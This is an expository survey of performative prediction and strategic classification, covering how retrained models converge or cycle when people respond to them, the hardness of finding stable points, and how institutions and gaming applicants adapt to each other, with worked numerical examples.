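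An owner who wants the optimum has to experiment. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses one method, in which the owner splits the population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half, and moves toward the model that does better after people have responded. At a promotion level of 0.55, the platform could try 0.5 and 0.6, see profits of 0.063 and 0.090, and learn that it should promote more. This assumes that each half responds only to its own model, which may not hold if people in different halves talk to each other.

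Small experiments can also lead to a local optimum. Miller and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when ρ is below ½ if blending two models never produces data with a higher loss than blending their two data sets in the same proportions. If the model only shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters, small experiments can avoid this problem however strongly people respond.

Even the performative optimum is only as good as the loss it minimizes. For example, a platform can lower its prediction error by making viewers' tastes more uniform, which a viewer might reasonably not consider a success.

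### Faster ways to the stable point

Full refits take a lot of computation, so many systems instead adjust the current model a little in the direction that lowers its loss. The first proof that such gradient steps converge required people to respond more weakly than full refits do. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether this stricter condition was necessary, and it turned out not to be. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey explains why ρ < 1 is enough. At a distance *r* from the stable point, the slope of the loss on the stable point's data is at least γ*r*. The slope on the current data differs from it by at most *L*β*r*, which is smaller when ρ < 1. This difference can change the direction of the step but can't reverse it, so sufficiently small steps still move the model closer to the stable point.

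With one data point per update, progress is much slower. The expected squared distance falls in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* updates, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), so cutting the distance a hundredfold takes about 10,000 times as many updates. An owner can reduce the number of deployments by gathering more data before each one, but this takes more data overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that deploying after every data point works well when people respond weakly, and waiting works better when they respond more strongly.

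Full refits also have a problem when data is limited. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires ρ to be below ½ and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on only the latest data cannot beat the rate ρ^*t* in general. An owner might do better by also using old data, but they prove that no way of weighting past data sets can beat (ρ/2)^*t* on every problem. At ρ = 0.95, a method that reached this limit would need about seven rounds instead of 90, though they don't show that any method reaches it.

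They show that fitting to the average of the last two data sets can converge where fitting to the latest one fails. This result is for a related framework that measures the response to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and it raises the limit on the corresponding ratio from 1 to about 1.155.

The linear recursion suggests that averaging in old data helps when retraining overshoots, but slows convergence when retraining moves steadily in one direction. With *b* = −1, ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, while averaging the last two rounds gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.563, 0.406, converging to ½. With *b* = −0.95, ordinary retraining needs 90 rounds to reduce the distance from the fixed point a hundredfold, and averaging needs about 13. With *b* = +0.95, averaging raises the number from 90 to about 135. In Khorsandi and colleagues' simulation of credit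 scoring, going from one data set to two nearly halved the change in loss caused by people's responses, and adding more data sets helped progressively less.

Farina and Perdomo propose a different algorithm for owners who can collect plenty of data but rarely deploy. Their example is a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The algorithm chooses each deployment to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities. It first finds a random mixture of models that is stable as a whole, and if ρ is at most 1, the average of those models' parameters is also a stable model. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and does not increase as ρ approaches 1. This is a big improvement for a credit score with ten parameters and ρ = 0.999, where ordinary retraining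 could need 4,603 rounds to cut the distance a hundredfold, but the guarantee is of no practical use for a neural network with billions of parameters.

### When the model causes only part of the change

Usually some of the data do not depend on the model. Some borrowers never learn how the bank scores them, and interest rates and unemployment change for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic represent this by drawing a share α of the data from an outside source that the model does not affect, and the remaining 1 − α from people who respond to the model.

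Only the responsive share of the data, 1 − α, feeds back, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α)ρ. Retraining can keep up with the stable point even if ρ is above 1, as long as (1 − α)ρ is below 1. If half the data come from outside, a ratio of 1.5 falls to 0.75. A ratio of 0.95 falls to 0.475, so reducing the distance a hundredfold takes seven rounds instead of 90.

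A steady source of data that the model doesn't influence can also make the prediction settle closer to the goal. If half of the video platform's viewers ignore prominence and watch for one minute based on quality alone, then with *b* = 0.5 the prediction settles at 1⅓ minutes instead of 2.

But if the outside source drifts, the stable point moves with it. Suppose *b* is 0.95, half the data come from outside, and the average outcome in that half rises by 0.1 each round. The stable point then rises by about 0.095 a round, and the model eventually trails it by about 0.18, a gap that further retraining doesn't close.

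Lee and Zrnic tested both cases in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. They measured how much more loss retraining accumulated than always using the current stable point. When the outside data stayed the same, a larger outside share meant less extra loss, and retraining did best when nobody responded to the model at all. When the outside data changed at random every round, the order reversed, and retraining did better the faster the outside share faded.

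## Retraining when people respond strongly to the model

Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help, and so change the outcome a lot. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence from Wisconsin of such a jump. The convergence theorem for weak responses doesn't cover these jumps.

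In Perdomo and colleagues' example with a jump, the model predicts a single number. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is ½ or less and 0 if it is more, so there is no stable point. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and it is off by 1 every time.

The owner can calm the predictions by fitting each new one to all the outcomes so far. With squared error, the best fit is their average:

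| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Average of outcomes so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/2 |

From round 3 on, the prediction is exactly ½ in every odd round. In an even round *t* it is ½ + 1/(2(*t* − 1)), which is 0.505 by round 100. Each new outcome makes up a smaller share of the data, so it moves the prediction less. Averaging only the last two rounds can stop milder overshooting, but here the predictions cycle through 1, ½, ½.

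The outcomes never stop alternating between 1 and 0, though, because the prediction lands either on ½ or just above it. A prediction of ½ isn't stable either, because an owner who fixed it there would see a 1 every time and want to raise the prediction.

Refitting to all past outcomes, instead of only the latest, corrects overshooting but only slows runaway growth. The earlier linear recursion, with *a* = 1 and a start at 0, shows both cases. When *b* = −1.5, refits to the latest outcome swing ever wider, while refits to all outcomes give 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 and approach the stable point, 0.4. When *b* = 1.5, refits to all outcomes give 0, 1, 1.75, 2.375, 2.92 and keep growing, though more slowly than refits to the latest outcome. The same is true of small gradient steps. Hardt proves that, for squared error and a linear response, suitably shrinking steps converge whenever *b* is below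 1, however negative it is. An owner whose predictions are self-defeating can therefore avoid much of the problem by updating slowly.

### Finding a stable point can be intractable

If the response has no jumps and the parameters stay within fixed limits, a strongly convex loss guarantees that a stable point exists, however strong the response. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding one is *PPAD-hard* once the response ratio ρ is slightly above 1.

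PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take impractically long to find. The standard picture is a network of one-way roads where each junction has at most one road in and at most one road out. Someone starts at a junction with a road out and no road in, and has to find a dead end. One must exist, because the number of junctions is finite and the route can never return to a junction it has already passed. But the route can be extremely long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, which includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. Computer scientists doubt that fast methods exist for PPAD-hard problems, though nobody has proved that they don't.

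One of the arguments recasts a hard problem as retraining. The problem is to find a point *x* that some map T leaves unchanged. Suppose a population responds to a deployed model *x* with the data (1 − λ)*x* + λT(*x*), where λ is a small fraction. Retraining adopts those data as the next model, so a stable point satisfies *x* = (1 − λ)*x* + λT(*x*), which simplifies to *x* = T(*x*). Anyone who could find the stable point quickly could therefore solve the original problem quickly. A small λ brings ρ close to 1, but it also makes each retraining step smaller, so the owner has to locate the stable point more precisely to learn anything about T.

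How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the accuracy the owner wants. With a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is hard by the time ρ reaches about 1.07, and with a tolerance of 0.0001, by about 1.007. If ρ exceeds 1 by much less than the tolerance, fast methods exist even where plain retraining fails.

Finding a stable point can be hard even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model, provided that each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. Without the limits, the owner could find the stable point by solving linear equations. With them, each parameter may end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

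Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If the owner can learn about the population only by deploying a model and seeing what the refit returns, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds for every search strategy, not just retraining.

These are worst cases, and it is unknown how often real populations resemble them. An owner could also add a penalty to the loss until ρ falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful stable points.

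### Choosing among models at random

The owner can avoid this difficulty by using a *stable mixture* instead of a single model. A mixture picks at random among several models, and it is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that any no-regret learner produces a stable mixture, however people respond to the models, even if a small change in the model makes their response jump. The learner deploys *T* models in turn, and the mixture picks one of them uniformly at random each time the owner needs a model.

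A no-regret learner's guarantee holds even against an opponent who picks each data point after seeing the learner's model, so it also holds when people respond to the model, however they respond. The data the learner saw match the data the mixture produces, apart from sampling noise that averages out. So no fixed model beats the mixture by more than the learner's average regret.

Refitting to all past outcomes is a no-regret method for squared error. In the threshold example, the best fixed prediction in hindsight is ½. The learner's average loss exceeds the average loss of that prediction by 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. With ordinary retraining, the excess stays at 0.75.

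The general rates depend on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex but may be flat in places, and each deployment supplies one data point for a gradient step, the bound on the excess shrinks as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds. If the loss is strongly convex, the bound shrinks roughly as (log *T*)/*T*, and a tenfold cut takes somewhat more than ten times as many rounds. Squared error in an ordinary linear model isn't strongly convex at every data point, but a more elaborate method still achieves a bound of about *d*(log *T*)/*T*, where *d* is the number of parameters.

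The argument also holds if people remember earlier models. Even if today's data depend on every model deployed so far, no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arrived. However, those data may not resemble what the population would produce if the owner started drawing from the mixture now.

Deploying a new model for every data point requires a great many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm for owners who can rarely deploy needs only about *d* log(1/ε), where ε is the excess loss the owner will tolerate. The owner deploys a model near the middle of the permitted range and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, no model on the uphill side can do better on those data, so the owner rules out that side and next deploys a model from the middle of what remains. Once almost nothing remains, no single model beats every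 deployed model by more than a small margin. The owner can then, without further deployments, calculate weights for the deployed models so that no model beats the weighted mixture by more than that margin.

Ignoring constant factors, a model with ten parameters needs about 70 deployments to reach a tolerance of 0.001, compared with a million for gradient steps on a convex loss. The owner still needs on the order of a million data points for each deployment. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when the tolerance is small enough, no method can get by with many fewer deployments in the worst case.

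These guarantees need a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Farina and Perdomo give a small example of what can go wrong without one. The data always equal the prediction θ, which lies between 0 and 1, but the loss is 1 − (data − θ)², so for fixed data, predictions farther away have lower loss. Whatever mixture of predictions the owner uses, always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would lower the average loss on the data from that mixture by at least ¼.

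Even with a convex loss, the guarantee for a stable mixture covers only the average over all the models, so the latest model may keep changing, as it does in many games. Each student is also assessed by a single model drawn at random, so two students with the same record may be treated differently.

As with weak responses, a stable model can be the worst one available. If the video platform has *b* = 1.5 and caps its predictions at ten minutes, retraining raises the prediction to 10. Viewers then watch for 16 minutes, so the prediction stays at 10, the closest value the cap allows. But its error of six minutes is larger than any other permitted prediction would produce. A prediction of 0 would have been off by one minute.

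### What retraining settles on under strong feedback

Hardt considers outcomes that partly depend on something the model can't change. If *f* is the score that a model gives an item, the outcome for that item is *a* × *f** + *b* × *f*. Here *f** is a *stable signal*, such as the item's quality, and *a* is its strength. Let the scores measure distance from an average item, so that they can be negative. With squared error and the same kind of penalty as before, δ times the squared score, each refit gives

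next *f* = (*a* × *f** + *b* × *f*)/(1 + δ)

Hardt proves that this retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the absolute value of *b* is below 1 + δ, and that the limit is *a*/(1 + δ − *b*) times *f**. The limit ranks the items by *f**, even if the model's influence is much larger than the signal.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, a model that starts at 0 and has no penalty moves to 1, 4, 13 and then 40 times *f**. With δ = 6, it moves to 0.143, 0.204, 0.230 and then 0.242 times *f**, and converges to 0.25 *f**. When feedback is positive, any δ above *b* − 1 makes retraining converge, so the owner doesn't need to know *b* exactly. Setting δ to twice *b* removes more than half of the remaining distance to the limit in each round, however large *b* is.

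The scores rank the items correctly but are poor forecasts. At the limit, the outcome is 1.75 *f**, seven times the prediction. Without the penalty, a self-confirming forecast exists at −0.5 *f**, but feedback this strong makes it rank the best items last.

Hardt concludes that retraining recovers item quality even on a platform where display order accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, retraining converges to exactly *f** without any penalty, although it takes 44 rounds to cut the remaining distance a hundredfold. This result assumes that feedback is equally strong for every item, but gaming makes it stronger for some items than for others.

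Suppose item A has a signal of 1 and its seller does nothing about its score. Item B has a signal of 0.8, and its seller buys clicks in proportion to its score, two for each point. With *a* = 1 and δ = 3, the scores develop like this:

| Refits | Score of A | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The ranking was right after one refit but has been wrong ever since, and the process converges with the worse item first. Hardt's formulas allow for this because each item's limit depends on its own feedback, and Hardt notes that these limits need not follow *f**. The conclusion that retraining preserves the ranking is therefore too optimistic for a platform where some sellers game their scores more than others.

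A heavier penalty can put A back ahead of B. A's limit is 1/(1 + δ) and B's is 0.8/(δ − 1), so they are equal at δ = 9 and A leads above that. But at δ = 19 the scores are 0.05 and 0.044, and noise in the data could easily hide so small a gap. The owner also can't calculate the threshold without knowing how strongly B's seller responds.

Applying Hardt's calculation from two successive updates to each item separately works better here. B's score rises by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so *b*/(1 + δ) is ½, which gives *b* = 2 and a signal of 0.8. But a seller who buys clicks has an incentive to change tactics between rounds, which would invalidate the calculation.

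Hardt's other remedy is to rescale the scores after each refit so that their overall size stays fixed. If the feedback is positive and equal for all items, this recovers the right ranking however strong the feedback is, from any start except the exact opposite of *f**. It doesn't help when the feedback is unequal. If the platform rescales A's and B's scores so that their squares add up to 1, the scores settle at about 0.35 for A and 0.94 for B.

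Language models that train partly on their own output are another case of strong feedback, with human text as the stable signal. Suppose each new training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model. By Hardt's calculation, each round removes 10% of the model's remaining distance from human text, so halving the distance takes seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds new data in the same proportions, halving the distance eventually requires about a thousand times as many total rounds. Keeping old data reduced the overshooting in the threshold example, but here it preserves old errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, so the calculation leaves out errors from small samples.

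### Several models and one population

Drivers respond to several navigation apps at once, so each app trains on data that its competitors helped to shape. An earlier theorem guaranteed that retraining converges here if the squares of the developers' response ratios sum to less than 1. Eleven developers with a ratio of 0.3 each meet that condition, but adding a twelfth pushes the sum above 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* removes the limit for mixtures. If every developer uses a no-regret method, the record of all their models together is stable, meaning that no developer would have gained much by switching to one fixed model.

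This again concerns the average, whereas Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, follow the models themselves and find that they can become chaotic. In their setting, several predictors each use a model to forecast the same outcome from the same features. Each model divides a total weight of 1 among the features, and the more weight the models put on a feature, the less it contributes to the outcome. After every round, each predictor shifts weight toward the features that would have lowered its loss, by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

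If the learning rates are small enough, the models converge under mild technical conditions to a stable point, which in this set-up also has the lowest total loss. For any fixed learning rate, however, the models behave chaotically if their total influence on the outcome is large enough. Piliouras and Yu prove this for two features and predictors that share a learning rate. The models then have cycles of every possible length, and there is an infinite set of starting points from which any two sequences repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

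Their numerical example has a stable point where the first feature gets a weight of 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a start at 0.2, their formula gives these weights:

| Learning rate | Weight on the first feature, round by round |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.20, 0.83, 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 |

Close to the stable point, each round multiplies the distance from it by about 1 − 4.2 × learning rate × (1 + total influence). This factor is −0.26 for the slower rate and −2.15 for the faster one. In the linear recursion, a factor of −2.15 would make the values swing ever wider, but the weights here can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so they wander inside it. Piliouras and Yu saw the same behaviour in simulations where the predictors estimated the slope of their loss from small samples.

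The mixture theorem still applies to predictors that reduce their learning rates over time, as no-regret versions of this method do. With a fixed rate, the number of predictors matters because their influences add up. If each has an influence of 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, the models can settle at 0.7 with eight predictors, but a ninth makes that point unstable. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 18 predictors.

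## Classifiers and the people they judge, adapting in turn

The retraining theorems summarise people's response in a few constants, whereas strategic classification derives it from what each person stands to gain. An institution publishes a classifier, such as a rule for approving loans, and people can change their features (the facts about them that the classifier uses) at a cost to get a favourable decision. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this as a game in which the institution moves first and each person responds with the change that serves them best. The institution tries to classify people correctly according to their original features. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that get close to the lowest possible error for one natural class of costs, but they prove that for costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard,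 so no known fast method always works.

Some people respond to a classifier by becoming better qualified rather than by gaming it. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes features that affect a person's qualification from features that are only correlated with it. Opening extra accounts to raise a credit score doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay, but paying off a debt may. The results below mostly concern pure gaming.

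### How far to move a pass mark

Suppose candidates' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an institution wants to pass everyone with an ability of at least 60. Candidates can raise their marks by gaming, and each is willing to add up to 10 marks this way in order to pass. If the pass mark is 60, everyone with an ability of 50 or more passes. If the institution raises it to 70, only those with an ability of 60 or more pass, as intended.

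This accuracy places a burden on qualified people. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. With the pass mark at 70, a quarter of the qualified candidates have to raise their scores, by five marks on average, so the burden is one eighth of the value of a pass. A pass mark of 65 would leave half of the original errors but only a quarter of that burden. Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the ordinary pass mark increases the burden, provided that looking more qualified always costs more and looking less qualified costs nothing.

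The burden may also fall unevenly. If gaming costs one group twice as much, its members can add only five marks, so qualified members with abilities from 60 to 65 fail. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers a subsidy in which the institution pays part of the disadvantaged group's costs. Paying half would remove the disparity in this example, but the institution would then be funding the gaming it wanted to offset.

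An institution can calculate the mark of 70 only if it knows how much people will raise their scores to meet it. If it instead keeps refitting the mark to the latest scores, it ends up at 65. At a mark of 60, candidates with abilities from 50 to 60 all score exactly 60, and almost none of them are qualified, so the next refit raises the mark by the smallest possible step. This repeats until the mark reaches 65, where half of the candidates bunched at the mark are qualified and raising it further no longer reduces errors.

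If the institution changes the mark only when doing so would reduce errors, every mark from 65 to 70 is stable. An institution that starts at 60 and refits therefore stops at 65 and keeps passing unqualified candidates with abilities from 55 to 60, while one that starts at 70 stays there and makes no errors.

### What a few honest people do to the stable points

These stable points exist only because everyone games the classifier. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that in a one-dimensional setting like this, no stable point remains if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, never change their features.

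Suppose that 10% of the candidates never game. The mark again creeps up from 60, but honest candidates with abilities between 60 and the mark now fail, and their scores show it. Once the mark passes about 64.7, raising it again would fail more qualified people (the honest ones below the mark and the qualified part of the bunch) than unqualified ones. Lowering the mark to 60 makes fewer errors, because it passes the whole bunch and the only extra people it passes are honest and qualified. The mark then starts creeping up again. Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated a similar process with 100,000 people and found large swings even when almost everybody gamed.

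The trouble arises because people who know the rule perfectly either move exactly to the cutoff or stay where they are, which leaves a spike in scores at the cutoff and a gap below it. Real scores often look different. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans on good terms. Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's school exit exams did have spikes at the cutoffs, but teachers caused them by adjusting students' scores, and the spikes disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

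Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called *noisy response*, in which each person reacts to a version of the rule that contains a small random error. Some people then overshoot the mark and others fall short, so the spike becomes a hump and the data change gradually as the mark moves. They prove that a locally stable classifier then exists, meaning one that no small change would appear to improve, judged on the data it produces. Under mild conditions, this remains true with any share of honest people. The proof doesn't show that retraining will reach such a classifier.

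Assuming perfect gaming can also make the mark too strict. If 60% of candidates are honest and the rest game, a mark of 70 fails the honest candidates with abilities from 60 to 70, while a mark of 60 passes the gaming candidates with abilities from 50 to 60. The lower mark makes fewer errors, but an institution that expects everyone to game would choose 70. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that, among a broad class of behaviours in which nobody spends more than a favourable decision is worth, perfect gaming leads to the highest optimal mark and the largest social burden.

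### A learning rule that switches for ever

*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Perceptron, a standard method that learns from one person at a time, can fail to find a perfect classifier even when one exists and everyone games the system. A bank using the Perceptron gives each feature a weight and approves an applicant if the weighted sum is zero or more. It subtracts the applicant's features from the weights after a wrong approval and adds them after a wrong rejection.

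In their example, three applicants have two features each. The bank should reject A, at (−1, 0), and C, at (−0.5, −1), and approve B, at (0, −1). Each can move their features by a distance of up to 0.5. A applies once, and then B and C take turns:

| Applicant | Weights | Features shown | Decision | New weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | approve (wrong) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | approve (right) | (1, 0) |
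| C | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | approve (wrong) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | reject (wrong) | (1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | approve (wrong) | (1, 1) |

The last two rows repeat forever, and both decisions are wrong every time. With weights of (1, 0.5), the bank would be right about all three applicants, because B would be 0.45 short of approval and could make that up, while A and C would each be 0.89 short and could not. The bank never finds these weights because C, after gaming, shows exactly the same features as B, so the amount the bank subtracts after judging C cancels the amount it adds after judging B.

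Ahmadi and colleagues repair the rule with two changes. The bank raises the bar for approval by α, the furthest anyone will move. It also corrects the features it learns from. People move no further than they need to, so anyone who has gamed the system ends up exactly at the bar. If such a person should have been rejected, the bank moves their features back by α before it updates the weights. This may put them further back than they started, but that does no harm because it only makes them look more clearly unqualified.

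In the example, the bank still gets A wrong and sets the weights to (1, 0), but the bar is now 0.5. B moves by 0.5 and is approved. C would have to move by 1, so C stays put and is rejected. The bank makes no further mistakes.

More generally, suppose that a line through the origin separates the two groups' true features, and that everyone is at least a margin *m* from this line and at most R from the origin. The repaired rule then makes at most ((R + α)/*m*)² mistakes, compared with at most (R/*m*)² for the ordinary Perceptron without gaming. In the example, R is about 1.12 and *m* about 0.24, so the limits are 44 and 21.

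The proof compares the weight vector's progress in the right direction with its length. The corrected features lie on the right side of the separating line by at least *m*, so each mistake moves the weights at least *m* in the direction of the perfect weights. Each mistake also adds at most (R + α)² to their squared length. After M mistakes, the weights have moved at least M*m* in the right direction, but their length is at most √M(R + α). Their length can't be less than their progress in one direction, which gives the bound. In the cycle, by contrast, C's gamed features lie on the wrong side of the line, so the update for C undoes the progress made by B's.

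The bank changes the weights only after a mistake, so the bound also limits the number of revisions, and the weights must eventually stop changing. But the bank has to know α, and α may differ between people by at most half the margin. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version that learns α as it runs.

B still has to game every time. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the repaired rule can allow endless gaming. It offers algorithms that look for the separator with the widest margin and, under suitable assumptions, limit both mistakes and gaming. In tests on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data, these algorithms generally led to fewer mistakes and less gaming. No algorithm could end the gaming in the three-person example, though, because C can copy B, if only just.

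All of these rules measure gaming as a distance. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) instead uses a manipulation graph, which lists the changes that each applicant can make. In that setting, the institution can also pick its classifier at random. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes the case where applicants see which classifier was drawn before they change their features from the case where they must respond without knowing.

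### Learning when no perfect classifier exists

Real data rarely allow a perfect separation, and Ahmadi and colleagues left open the case where none exists. Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, address this case by learning only from people whom the classifier rejects. In their model, people misrepresent their features only when doing so gets them accepted, so rejected people show their true features. The classifier's owner asks an expert to review rejected people near the decision boundary and updates the weights when one of them should have been accepted.

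This method tolerates only a small share of wrong labels. With ten features, 95% confidence and a target of disagreeing with the best linear rule on at most 5% of people, fewer than 1% of the labels may be inconsistent, ignoring constant factors. The proof also assumes that people's features are spread roughly evenly in all directions. The method also requires the true labels of rejected people. An employer can pay someone to reread rejected applications, but a bank doesn't see whether someone it turned down would have repaid.

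### Trusting the score less than the data suggest

Often the decision is a matter of degree, such as an interest rate or a search ranking. Re-estimating the rule after each round may then lead to a stable rule, but Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this rule relies too much on the data people can manipulate.

Consider a search engine that estimates a website's quality *q* as a weight *w* times a visible score. Websites differ in how well they can game the score, and they do more of it when the score counts for more. If *g* is a website's gaming ability, its score is

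score = *q* + *w* × *g*

Let *q* and *g* be unrelated, measure both from their averages, and give each a variance of 1. When the search engine compares quality with the latest scores, the best weight is their covariance, 1, divided by the variance of the score, 1 + *w*². Re-estimation therefore follows

next *w* = 1/(1 + *w*²)

Starting from 0, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at a stable point (or fixed point) of 0.68.

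The search engine would do better with a lower weight than the one it settles on. Its estimate is *wq* + *w*²*g*, so its average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴. This error is 0.318 at the settling point and reaches its minimum, 0.289, at *w* = 0.59. At the first re-estimate, *w* = 1, the error is 1, the same as if the search engine ignored the score.

Lowering the weight slightly reduces the search engine's error. If the search engine cuts the weight from 0.68 to 0.67, websites game less, and the clearer scores reduce the error by about 0.0064. The weight is now slightly too low for the new data, but this adds only about 0.0004, because the error changes very little near its minimum. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive fixed point, whether or not quality and gaming ability are related.

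The search engine has to commit to the lower weight. Once it uses 0.59, a regression on the new data gives an estimate of 0.74, so every check of the data makes the weight look too low. If the engine resumes re-estimating, the weight returns to 0.68.

When gaming ability varies more, re-estimation may not settle. If it varies *k* times as much as quality (in standard deviations), the rule becomes next *w* = 1/(1 + *k*²*w*²), and the weights approach a fixed point only if *k* is at most 2. With *k* = 3, the weights go 0, 1, 0.1, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 and eventually alternate between 0.87 and 0.13. The average squared error over this cycle is about 3, three times what it would be if the search engine ignored the score. A constant weight of one third would reduce the error to 0.56.

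The advice to trust the score less depends on what the owner wants. A college might value skill at preparing for tests as well as aptitude. In the simple case with *k* = 1, if that skill makes up more than about 38% of what the college is trying to match, the best weight is above the fixed point. The result can also reverse if the owner values the effort people put into raising the score.

Competition also makes commitment difficult. A bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a market of many banks tends toward the fixed point, even though every bank would get more accurate data if they all relied on it less.

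*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field test in Kenya in which participants earned a reward if a phone app guessed that they had a high income. When people knew the scoring rule, one designed to anticipate manipulation performed 13% better on average than standard estimators. This supports planning for people's response, but the 13% gain was not measured against a rule that was repeatedly re-estimated. Participants who knew the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, as would be expected if responses are noisy.

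### Whoever adapts more slowly leads

A search engine that commits to a weight acts as a *leader*. It chooses the rule that works best once websites have made their best response, and the outcome is its leader equilibrium. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the roles can reverse, depending on how fast each side adapts.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, and the filter's owner can plan for that. But if the owner retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's success depends on the retrained filter, so spammers do best by sending the emails that shift the retraining most in their favour. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares, then log back on.

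A classifier's owner who updates it slowly can provably reach the owner's leader equilibrium, while one who updates it quickly ends up at the leader equilibrium of the people being judged. The proofs assume that people are no-regret learners and that the faster side has enough time to adapt between the slower side's moves.

A slow owner who merely refits still ends at a fixed point, like the search engine at 0.68. The slow owner's leader equilibrium is a performative optimum, so the owner has to experiment to find it, whereas a fast owner only has to keep refitting. With the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the guaranteed average excess loss falls only as T^(−1/4) over T revisions, so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many revisions.

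Both sides can be better off when the owner follows. Suppose the outcome equals a person's true feature, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the owner predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature each person shows by a weight. People want high predictions, and each can add up to 2 to the feature they show. If the owner leads, people add 2 whatever the weight is, so the owner's best weight is 0.2. The average squared error is then 0.8, and people raise their predictions by 0.4.

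If people lead, they know that adding *s* will lower the weight to 1/(1 + *s*²). Their gain, *s*/(1 + *s*²), is largest when they add only 1. The weight is then 0.5, the error falls to 0.5 and people's gain rises to 0.5. This example is rather artificial because the owner's formula has no constant term. With one, the owner could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone and make no error.

In Zrnic and colleagues' logistic regression example, the classifier's owner estimates the probability that a person deserves a yes. This example is more convincing because only people who deserve a no change their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the people lead, whatever the original data look like.

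They checked this in simulations with 100 people, each with one feature. The slower side made 50,000 updates, and the faster side made 200 after each of them. When people could move their feature by up to 2, both sides did clearly better with the people leading if 10% or 50% of them deserved a yes. The order of play made no difference in the long run if 90% deserved a yes, or at any of these shares when people could move by only 1. In a second set of simulations, with two features and a penalty for moving instead of a limit, both sides again did better with the people leading when the penalty was small. The advantage shrank as the penalty grew, and disappeared at the highest penalty if 90% deserved a yes.

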